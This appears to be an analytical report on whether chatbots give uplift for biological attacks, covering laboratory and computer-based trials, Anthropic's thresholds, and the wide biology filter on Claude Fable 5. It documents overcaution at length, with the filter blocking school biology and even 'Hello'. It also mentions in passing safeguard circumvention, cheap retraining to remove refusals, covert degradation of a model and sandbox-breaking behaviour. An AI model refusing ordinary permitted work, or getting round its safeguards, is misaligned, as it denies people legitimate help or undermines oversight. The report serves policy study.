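Responding to sceptics in September 2025, Anthropic placed AI-assisted biological attacks "firmly in the category of low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and admitted that its own staff disagreed about the size of the risk. Its case rested on how bad an attack could be and on the falling cost of attempting one. A virus can spread far beyond its first victims, and cheaper DNA synthesis and standardised kits have removed some of the practical obstacles to an attack. Unlike a web page, a chatbot can also respond when an experiment goes wrong.

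Anthropic's only evidence on hands-on skill was a 2024 pilot in which eight people followed basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with the internet alone. The Claude users did no better, because everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that the skill barrier may be lower than sceptics believe. That is a fair reading, but the company's threshold concerns the help a model adds, and if novices can manage with the internet alone, the danger does not come from the chatbot. The pilot was too small and its protocols too easy to settle the matter, and Anthropic was already helping to pay for a larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum.

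### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results of that trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from late June to late August 2025. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT.) One senior author works at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In a post on the trial, METR (2026) framed the question as whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory tasks they could not do without it.

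The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks. Three of the tasks formed a core series that stood in for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, and participants worked with a harmless virus. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

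The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, starting with Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 and later including GPT-5. The researchers used versions without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what the models could do rather than the help the public would get. The judges did not know which group a sample came from.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, as the researchers had planned for | 18.8% | 40.4% |
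| Core sequence, as outside forecasters predicted | 12% | 27% |
| Core sequence, actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Growing cells, one of the core tasks | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The main result shows no benefit from AI, but only nine people finished the sequence. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that, with so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them. The margin of error includes both a success rate with AI that is a quarter of the rate without it and one that is 2.6 times as high.

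The AI group did better at growing cells and finished that task about six days sooner. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly 6% of the time. The gap was wider among people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%), although that comparison excludes people who dropped out. The AI users also got further toward each goal and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

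Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they devised after the trial. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was about 86%.

That makes a modest benefit a reasonable bet but falls well short of proving one. The trial is more informative about large effects. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports "some confidence" that there had not been one. Anthropic had been ready to accept an uplift of up to 2.8 times in its planning trial, but that limit does not apply to the laboratory trial, even though the top of the laboratory range falls just below it. The planning trial compared marks for a written plan, while the laboratory trial compared the chances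 of finishing a task.

It is unclear whether the trial overstates or understates the risk. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so even the nine successes do not show that a novice could carry out a whole project alone. But AI might help with the planning and acquisition that the trial left out, and a determined attacker would have longer than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case for frontier AI.

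Forecasters also thought laboratory skill was only part of the danger. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they expected that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. Their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

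### Why the novices failed

Hong and colleagues found signs that both a lack of hands-on skill and bad advice held the novices back. Better chatbots would do little about the first problem but could reduce the second, so the result could soon be out of date. Each group named YouTube as its most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video can show technique. People who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells. The AI users' confidence in the models fell during the trial, while the internet group became surer that AI would have helped them.

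In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong answers. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined this with colleagues from SecureBio and the research institute RAND in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Participants had to choose the right components on a computer before starting the practical work. In the original count, 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials asked for the correct ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle.

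But many of those 56 had asked for several components, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks and found that, in their last attempt, 27 had used a wrong combination and four more had picked an unsuitable method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded at the bench, 12 did. That is 41%, about double the rate that the original count implied. The figure may overstate novices' ability, since people who choose well may also work more carefully. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can know how the others would have done with the right components.

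They also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes and gave better answers to badly worded questions. They inferred that a new trial could find more uplift, which is plausible. But novices need more than better advice, and it would take another trial to show how much that advice helps at the bench.

Just over a week earlier, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists had argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that biosecurity experts rely too much on inexperience as a defence, because the simplest forms of misuse need only foundational skills. They drew on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. The trial partly supports their argument. More than half of the internet-only group learned to keep cells alive, which the trial's researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher, but very few people in either group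 completed all three core tasks.

### Large gains at a keyboard

Novices gained far more from AI when the whole task took place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people without biology expertise questions and exercises from eight sets of tests, some of which took up to 13 hours. Accuracy was just over 17% for people with AI, between three and four times the roughly 5% for those with only the internet. The paper reports that people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

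| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| One part of ABC-Bench (biology and programming) | 16.7% | 77.8% | Not given |
| Long virology design exercise | 58.2% | 53.4% | Not given |

The comparison with experts is less striking than it looks, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Ten people without a science background did all the written and multiple-choice tests, and some participants had experience of evaluating AI models or writing prompts for them, which a typical novice would lack. In the exercise in the last row, everyone received the key scientific paper in advance, and AI added nothing. This exception may be the most useful result, because it suggests that much of the benefit elsewhere came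 from finding and sorting information, as SecureBio had also noticed when it tested ChatGPT agent.

On most tests, the AI models scored higher on their own than novices did using them. The laboratory trial showed a similar pattern, in which the models were capable but users could not get good answers from them. As models get better at handling vague questions, that gap could close even if their knowledge of biology did not improve.

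Zhang and colleagues also reported that 89.6% of the AI users gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, and concluded that existing protections hardly hinder misuse. This is little evidence about the classifiers introduced in 2025, because only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the only Claude model in the study that Anthropic had released with them. It does suggest that trained refusals alone gave little protection.

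Scores on virology tests began rising before the tightening. By early 2025 o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, and Claude went from below the experts to well above them within a year. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* of November 2026, the developer of a newer model placed it among the highest scorers on the Virology Capabilities Test, but cautioned that the test does not measure the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

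More recent tests have models do multi-step work with software rather than answer questions. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading models matched or beat experts at such tasks, and o4-mini wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to complete a routine DNA procedure. Such robots could eventually make a user's lack of manual skill matter less, though a novice would still need access to one. The scores exclude tasks the models refused, so they reflect the models' ability, not what a member of the public could obtain.

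*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, described the evidence on laboratory work as mixed and said uplift might be much greater for digital analysis. It also suggested that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can recognise a bad answer. Nobody appears to have run a laboratory trial of comparable size with such people.

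SecureBio built the VCT, and its staff co-wrote the study by Zhang and colleagues and the reanalysis of the laboratory trial. Much of the evidence for concern therefore comes from one organisation that exists to prevent biological attacks. Its figures may well be right, but an independent replication would be stronger evidence than another test from the same group.

### From "cannot rule out" to CB-1

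Anthropic published the third version of its RSP on 24 February 2026, a few days after the trial results. In the accompanying post, Anthropic explained why it still did not know, after nine months of further testing, whether its models had crossed the novice threshold. The models now passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. The laboratory trial had not resolved this, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are on sale before they finish. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and conceded that its pre-set levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected.

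The post was more positive about the safeguards. According to the post, ASL-3 "did prove feasible" and the company had introduced it at reasonable cost to its operations. The RSP had also pushed the company to build better classifiers, and other developers had adopted similar policies and, in some cases, similar filters. This assessment covers engineering and budgets, but the post doesn't estimate how many harmless questions the classifiers had blocked, which was what scientists were complaining about.

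Anthropic later moved beyond "cannot rule out" and now treats several Claude models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as having reached the novice threshold, which has been renamed CB-1 and limited to chemical and biological weapons. No published trial shows a novice crossing that threshold with a chatbot's help. The change seems to reflect the models' steadily rising abilities more than any single result. It made little difference to the protections, since ASL-3 already covered such models, but it shifted the argument to the next threshold.

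A model reaches that threshold, CB-2, if it could replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team needs to design and use a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic had begun to test trained biologists as well as novices. In a trial of Claude Mythos Preview, plans by people with PhDs scored 0.64 on average with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, though graders judged no plan fully workable. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2.

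Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have reached the threshold, but objected to how Anthropic had come to that conclusion. It rested heavily on the personal judgement of what may have been fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that human participants in one automated test had received two to ten times the resources given to the model, so its score may have understated its ability. Anthropic had asked outsiders to check its work on some other dangers, such as models acting on their own, but reported no such check for chemical and biological weapons.

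### If another model will answer

Even a real danger would not justify refusals that an attacker can avoid by switching to another chatbot. At least one model refused almost nothing in the protein-design test by Weidener and colleagues, so someone turned away by Claude could easily have found another model that would answer. A blocked attacker loses the difference in help between the blocked model and the best one that still answers.

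Suppose, for illustration, that a novice has a 10% chance of finishing some task with the internet alone, 14% with the best model available and 13% with the best rival. If only the leading company blocks the request, the novice's chance falls to 13%, and if every company blocks it, the chance falls to 10%. Each company can truthfully say that its own refusals achieve very little while the others keep answering, but together the refusals would remove all of the models' help. One company's block also does little harm to an honest scientist who can switch freely, but much more to one whose employer allows only that company's chatbot.

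Rivals were doing less about biological risks than Anthropic and OpenAI in mid-2025, at least in public. Ho and Berg found that Google DeepMind and Meta had reported less thorough tests, and found no information from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek on whether they had run any. The gap later narrowed. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best-targeted refusals in Weidener and colleagues' test. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Google DeepMind is to work closely with an AI Biosecurity Lab that Britain set up in autumn 2026, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

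Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to safeguard. A developer's classifiers run on its servers, so a downloaded copy comes without them, and users can cheaply retrain a model to stop refusing. The developer can still remove dangerous material from the training data, as OpenAI did for its open-weight gpt-oss models. A model that never learned the material is harder to make dangerous, though filtering may also make it less useful for legitimate biology.

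Open-weight models have generally been weaker than the best closed ones, so refusals by the leading companies' models at least delay an attacker's access to the most capable help. How useful the delay is depends on what happens in the meantime, such as whether governments tighten checks on DNA orders. Hindustan Times reports RAND's view that no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to use AI to make a weapon, and that refusals have to work alongside controls on materials and efforts to detect misuse.

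Some attackers may not compare AI models before choosing one, either. The people who reportedly asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons in 2025 were using one of the best-known chatbots in the world, so OpenAI could suspend their accounts. If they had run a downloaded model on their own computers, its developer would have had no record of their questions and no accounts to suspend.

Chatbot refusals may also address a smaller danger than the one posed by specialised biology models. A New York Times analysis, summarised in Greek by enikos.gr, quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, who called the effect of models such as Claude on current biosecurity risk relatively limited. He expected this to change as developers improve models built for biological research. Some of those models, which filters on Claude or ChatGPT do not cover, can already design working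 genomes for viruses that do not exist in nature.

The weak trial evidence makes it harder for the companies to act together. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching one of its thresholds would help persuade other developers and governments to require safeguards too. In its February post, it admitted that it had only a weak case for asking them to do so because it was uncertain itself.

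## Claude Fable 5 launches with almost all biology blocked, June to September 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model, with a filter that sent almost every biology question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners. Anthropic judged that the filters made Fable 5 safe enough to sell to everyone. The laboratory trial published in February had found no large benefit to novices, but Anthropic widened its blocking because it had begun to worry about people who already know biology.

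### Why the filter grew so wide

Since May 2025 Anthropic had aimed its classifiers at a narrow set of weapons questions, on the theory that a novice would need long guidance. When it released Fable 5, it said it was no longer certain that this was enough. Well-resourced groups might want help with dangerous research, and the new model was better at scientific work. Such groups would employ trained people whose questions would mostly resemble those of any other laboratory, so a filter that recognises only obvious weapons questions would miss most of them.

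Anthropic gave an example from gene therapy, which uses modified viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells. The model had predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of such a virus's outer shell. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, the company thought the result was promising for medicine, but that the same skill could help someone design dangerous viruses.

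In August Anthropic wrote that its assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". It cited the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which judged that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. To show how hard it is to tell legitimate research from malicious research, Anthropic gave the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

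Anthropic did not claim that the model had reached CB-2, the danger level one step above the one that had triggered ASL-3, so the wide filter was a precaution.

Anthropic's reason for blocking school biology, and not only research questions, was practical. A very broad classifier was ready at once, whereas one that separates harmless questions from dangerous ones needs many rounds of tuning. Anthropic wrote that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the model for everyone "by weeks or months".

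The argument is good, though limited. If Anthropic had held Fable 5 back, biologists would have kept using Opus 4.8, which answered the questions Fable 5 blocked. Everyone else got the better model sooner. The estimate of the delay also looks fair, since the improved classifier arrived on 6 August, 58 days after the launch.

It is less clear why the launch filter had to be so crude. Anthropic had known since January 2025, from the work of Sharma and colleagues, that a detailed list of harmless subjects improves a classifier. The August update relied largely on a more detailed list of this kind, and Anthropic could presumably have written more of it before June. The launch filter was therefore probably crude because of the release date as well as the technical difficulty.

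Anthropic soon had another reason to be cautious. Shortly after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because researchers had found a way around the filters, according to news.at's *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei*. Anthropic suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls at the end of June.

### What a fallback does for the user

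Unlike a refusal, a fallback gives the user an answer, but from a less capable model. Users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to choose to continue with an older model after a block, but with Fable 5 the switch is automatic in Anthropic's own apps. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the app reruns the blocked request on an Opus model, shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Users can turn this off, in which case a block pauses the conversation.

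The conversation then stays with the Opus model. A user can switch back, but the filter may fire again because the original question is still in the conversation. One biology question can therefore move a long discussion of something else to the weaker model. The Opus model also has its own classifiers, so it may block the request too.

Users lose almost nothing on simple questions, such as what an enzyme does. They lose more on long research tasks, where scientists have the most reason to choose Fable 5.

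Developers using Claude through the API got a refusal by default. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) told them in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* to request the fallback separately in every call, including calls from retry buttons and from any smaller agents an application runs. Resending a refused question does not help, because the refused text remains in the history.

A developer who had set up the fallback could still miss a switch to Opus 4.8. If the filter blocked a request before any text had appeared, the streamed answer began with Opus 4.8's text, and only the model name and usage record showed the change. A scientist using another company's product might therefore see a refusal, a labelled switch or an unmarked answer from the weaker model, depending on how that company wrote its software.

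People who test AI models ran into the same problem. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, most of them used the API and received outright refusals. Those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had to search separate logs to see which model had answered each question. A published biology score for Fable 5 could therefore include answers from Opus 4.8 or zeros for questions that never reached Fable 5.

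### The complaints of June

The day after the launch, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the filter sent the question to the weaker model. By the time the newsletter published *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Fable 5 was answering the same question normally. Anthropic may have adjusted the filter within days of the launch, although one question asked twice can't prove it.

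Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported that Fable 5 blocked messages as simple as "Hello," according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'*. This is probably because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its stored memory of the user. A disease modeller's files presumably mention pathogens often. If so, the filter was reacting to material from Famulare's work, and he could not have avoided the block by changing his question.

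Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, mocked the new model on social media: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you." His post also attacked a different restriction. Anthropic had planned to secretly make Fable 5 less useful to people developing large AI models. It dropped the secrecy within days of the launch and apologised, Fortune (2026) reported. The programmer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's developer account as promising that those requests would now fall back visibly, "the same as our safeguards for cyber and bio". The secrecy complaint never applied to biology, because Anthropic's apps had told users about the switch from the start, but some press coverage confused the two restrictions.

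Anthropic's main defence was that about 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. The Register asked Anthropic to quantify the refusals and got no immediate reply. It pointed out that even a small percentage of an estimated 18 to 30 million users is a lot of people. If one user in twenty met a block, between 900,000 and 1.5 million people would be affected.

Anthropic's 95% figure is also a poor measure of how the filter affected biologists. If biology came up in 3% of sessions and the filter stopped all of them, the figure would still be accurate as long as blocks in other fields affected no more than another 2%.

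### A test with exam questions

The best early measurement comes from *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the broad exam that Anthropic's researchers had also used in 2025. The questions were the first 15 from each of eight subjects. Three subjects had nothing to do with weapons, three were ordinary courses close to biology or chemistry, and two were subjects where the testers expected some blocking. The testers sent each question separately to Fable 5 through Claude Code, with an instruction to reply with only a letter, and then repeated the test on Opus 4.8.

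| Subject | Why the testers chose it | Blocked on Fable 5 | Blocked on Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | Unrelated to weapons | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | Unrelated to weapons | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | Unrelated to weapons | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| High-school biology | Ordinary course | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | Ordinary course | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
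| College medicine | Ordinary course | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | Some blocking expected | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | Some blocking expected | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and another about how the body senses chemicals. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so the testers could attribute the blocks to Fable 5's filter rather than a fault in the questions or the test software. The test also supports Anthropic's argument for fallbacks, since a user of the ordinary app would have received answers to all these questions from Opus 4.8. Claude Code instead returned an error, and the testers warned that one such error could halt a longer automated job.

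The testers' headline figure, 43 blocks in 120 questions (36%), is not very informative because it depends on their choice of subjects. With only biology, medicine, chemistry and virology, the rate would have been 72%. A sample that reflected what people ask chatbots would have given a much lower rate.

They also stressed that the filter blocked more high-school biology questions than virology questions, 15 against 11, but this may be a coincidence. A gap that wide would appear about one time in ten even if the filter treated the two subjects alike, and the first 15 questions of a set are not a random sample. Even allowing for chance, though, the filter was probably blocking more than three-quarters of high-school biology questions like these. It seems to have reacted to biology as a subject, with little regard for how dangerous a question was, which fits Anthropic's later account of what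 it had intended.

The testers cautioned that Anthropic could change the filter at any time without changing the model, so their figures describe one moment. They used Opus 4.8 as the control, which suggests that they ran the test early in the summer, before Opus 5 became the fallback for biology.

### A biologist's case against the filter

While Fable 5 was offline, an anonymous biologist raised a broader objection in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post on the blog of the pseudonymous writer Cremieux. The biologist feared that governments would take Anthropic's warnings at face value and impose similar limits on every model, which could stop people from asking about their own health or coursework.

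The biologist argued that all technology is dual-use, so anyone who wants restrictions has to show that a particular technology does unusually more harm than good. The biologist cited controls on cryptography, which the US government once classed as a munition, as an example of regulation that did not last.

The biologist also argued that progress in biology is limited by slow experiments rather than by intelligence, and that an invention can't be built until the technologies it relies on exist. MRI scanners, for example, needed liquid helium, sensitive radio electronics and cheap computers. The biologist concluded that dangerous abilities should emerge gradually, leaving time to respond.

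This argument also works against the biologist's own side, because if slow experiments limit what a clever model can contribute, scientists lose less when a filter switches them to a slightly less clever one. Yet according to the same post, AI could save millions of lives through biology. Slow experiments may also limit work on weapons less than work on cures, because copying a known pathogen takes fewer new discoveries than developing a new drug.

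The most concrete criticism is about Anthropic's competence. Outsiders can't inspect its tests of biological danger, so the biologist examined BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark that Anthropic had released. One question asked which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes appeared to be from a mouse. The answer to another question did not match the species name in the reference database it cited. The biologist had spent about an hour on the first look and conceded that some of the criticisms might be mistaken.

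These errors, if real, are a reason for outside checks of the secret tests. They do not show that Anthropic overstated the danger, since a careless test can just as easily understate it. The post also carried an advertisement for Mechanize, which sells tests and training environments to AI developers, and relied on Mechanize's essays for much of its account of technological progress.

### The August retuning

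Anthropic replaced the classifier on its own services on 6 August and explained the change the next day. Over several weeks, its staff had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, asked for comments from experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised constitution and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

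People asking everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology gained most. Anthropic also expected doctors and nurses to get more help with clinical tasks. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, now Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* quoted one observer's joke that the model still wouldn't explain how babies are made, and noted that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task during the weeks of tuning.

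Anthropic illustrated the change with a diagram that places requests along a line from harmless to harmful. The classifier blocks everything past a certain point, which Anthropic deliberately sets short of the dual-use region. The classifier therefore also blocks a band of requests that are very likely harmless, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. At launch the margin covered most of ordinary biology, and the update made it much narrower without removing it. Anthropic intends the blocks inside the margin, although they are false positives to the people who made the requests.

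The 85% figure reflects badly on the launch filter. Of every 100 biology requests the filter had diverted, Anthropic was content to let Fable 5 answer about 85 two months later. The real share of harmless requests must have been higher still, because the other 15 included some harmless ones that fell within the safety margin.

Anthropic has described the 85% fall in different ways. In August, the company applied it to all biology fallbacks. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, it applied the figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the narrower description is right, the overall fall would have been smaller. For example, if a fifth of the original fallbacks were research requests that the filter still diverts, an 85% fall in the rest would reduce the total by 68%.

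Anthropic published no recall figure for the old classifier or the new one. It wrote only that it had verified the new one would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. Recall matters here because a fall in false positives can come from a better classifier or from a looser threshold, which also lets more harmful requests through. Anthropic described both, writing that the boundary had moved and that the classifier had become better at subtle distinctions.

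Outsiders could judge the balance if they knew what share of the same harmful requests each version blocked, with and without attempts to disguise them. Anthropic had released such a figure for Claude Opus 4. The August post also omits the number of biology requests Fable 5 had been diverting before the update, so nobody outside the company can convert the 85% into a number of people.

### Fable 5.1 and the professional biologist

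Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September with the new biology filter. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that there would be 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions. That figure could easily mislead working biologists, because Anthropic said in its announcement that life sciences research and development would still go to its Opus models.

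LatchBio, whose platform had hosted the refusal tests by Wintermute and colleagues, tested Fable 5.1 on its biology benchmarks on the day of release. In 10,552 runs, it found refusals across a wide range of work. On one benchmark the model answered only 7 of 100 tasks, and it refused all of the longest tasks.

| Kind of work | What Fable 5.1 did |
|---|---|
| Pathogen biology, such as resistance to antibiotics | Refused almost always |
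| Interpreting human genomes, such as how a variant affects response to a drug | Often refused |
| Writing analysis scripts and choosing statistical tests | Seldom refused |
| Counting genetic differences without interpreting them | Not refused |
| Experiments on mice, zebrafish and other model organisms | Never refused |

A biological-weapons filter has much less reason to block research on how a patient's genes affect their response to a drug than to block work on pathogens. LatchBio thought the danger of such research was less clear, and these requests may fall within the safety margin.

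On the biosecurity tasks the refusals came almost instantly, so the filter was probably reacting to the question itself. On the other benchmarks most came later, typically after the model had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. In 40% of these later refusals the model had opened a file in a format biologists use for single-cell data. LatchBio concluded that the block was probably triggered when the model read the raw data, which resembles the likely explanation for Famulare's "Hello". A scientist can't easily foresee such a block, and it wastes the work already done. LatchBio advised users to turn on a fallback.

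Refusal rates also depended on the software running the model. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 16.8% of the time in Claude Code but 49.3% in Pi, another program that gives a model access to files and tools. On most benchmarks, Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi. A model's refusal rate can therefore mislead unless the tester also names the software.

LatchBio's comparison gives some idea of what a biologist loses in a fallback. In one task, several tools disagreed on the number of missing stretches of DNA. Fable 5.1 counted only those that at least two tools had found, while Opus 5 counted all that any tool had found and greatly overcounted. A user might not notice the error because the answer looks complete. LatchBio picked such examples by hand because Fable 5.1 had answered too few tasks for a fair numerical comparison. LatchBio's business also depends on models that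 answer biologists' questions.

At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests that the filter blocked before an answer began. By October, its help page listed biology among the categories where it did charge for them, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the filters. The change makes it more expensive to probe the classifier with thousands of attempts, but honest users now also pay when the filter blocks them by mistake. Anthropic wrote that its false-positive rates were lowest in the categories it now charged for, but it did not publish the rates.

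### Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic then extended the broad filter to its Opus line. Opus 5 had kept the narrower safeguards of Opus 4.8 because Anthropic considered it less capable than Fable 5 at long, original research. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology and therefore has classifiers similar to Fable's. Dual-use questions put to Opus 5.5 go to Opus 5 instead. If Anthropic keeps to this reasoning, each new model above a certain level of capability will have the broad filter, and biologists outside the access programmes will be limited to roughly what Opus 5 can do.

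Anthropic says on the same page that it is starting to consider "a range of account trust signals" as it refines the safeguards. The page doesn't specify what the signals are or whether they affect biology. If they do, this would depart from the 2025 design, in which the classifier judged the content of a request and couldn't check who had sent it.

Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's early figures, which show about 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1, about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and about 55% fewer blocks overall.

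If almost all blocks were in biology and cybersecurity, a total fall of 55% means that biology accounted for roughly a quarter of them on Fable 5.1 (0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 60% = 55%). This estimate is sensitive to rounding, since the share would be 15% if the true total were 57%, and 35% if it were 53%. In any case, cybersecurity was probably the larger source of interruptions by the autumn.

Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1, but the report of the launch again gives no recall figure. Most biology research tasks still go to Opus 5, which was already the fallback in August.

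## Access programmes for vetted researchers, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both run trusted access programmes, which give vetted organisations or people, including some scientists, a less restricted model. A company can more safely answer a question about growing a virus if it knows who is asking. In 2025 a researcher had to approach the company privately. By late 2026 both companies were taking applications, and many more biologists had reason to apply because of the broad filter on Claude Fable 5.

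### Exemptions on request, 2025

When Anthropic added its classifiers to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it handled legitimate dual-use work through case-by-case exemptions. Researchers had to request these from the support team, and still did when Anthropic added the classifiers to Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. Anthropic could lift the classifiers for one customer without changing Claude for anyone else. An exempted virologist would presumably still encounter the refusals trained into the model, and the usage policy would still apply.

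This method required someone at Anthropic to judge each request. It suited a filter that Anthropic expected to affect a very narrow set of topics, but was less suited to the cheaper Sonnet line, which presumably had many more users.

OpenAI set up a more formal scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, in the same year. It is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, other signs of good governance, and what they want to use the model for. Institutions request an application from their account representative, which scientists with ordinary subscriptions don't have.

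Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas. The models still block anything associated with turning an organism into a weapon, or with other acute risks, and OpenAI still monitors for abuse. Under the categories OpenAI published with ChatGPT agent, the programme seems to relax the limits on high-risk dual-use biology but keep the ban on weaponisation. If the vaccine firm joined, its technician could probably get specific instructions for her failing culture, which the public version would withhold.

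### OpenAI's tiers in 2026

OpenAI now offers vetted scientists a choice between its general models with looser limits and a specialised model that the public cannot use.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the specialised model on 16 April and named Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute among the organisations using it. GPT-Rosalind is for work on molecules, proteins and genes that involves many steps and software tools. At first, only qualified enterprise customers in the United States could apply. They had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment.

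GPT-Rosalind beat the general model GPT-5.4 on six of the 11 kinds of research task in LABBench2. Its most notable gain was in designing the DNA and enzymes for cloning experiments, in which scientists copy a piece of DNA and insert it into another molecule. Ordinary users face limits in this area because OpenAI's public rules restrict genetic engineering. On the other five tasks, a scientist may gain more from looser limits on the general model than from switching to the specialised one.

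Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, also tested GPT-Rosalind on unpublished RNA sequences. The best of the model's ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what a sequence does and around the 84th at designing new ones. A single attempt would probably score lower.

OpenAI added Rosalind Biodefense, a tier for defensive work, in May. On 11 September it took GPT-Rosalind out of preview and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide, with published prices from 5 October. Approved organisations also get each new Rosalind model as it comes out.

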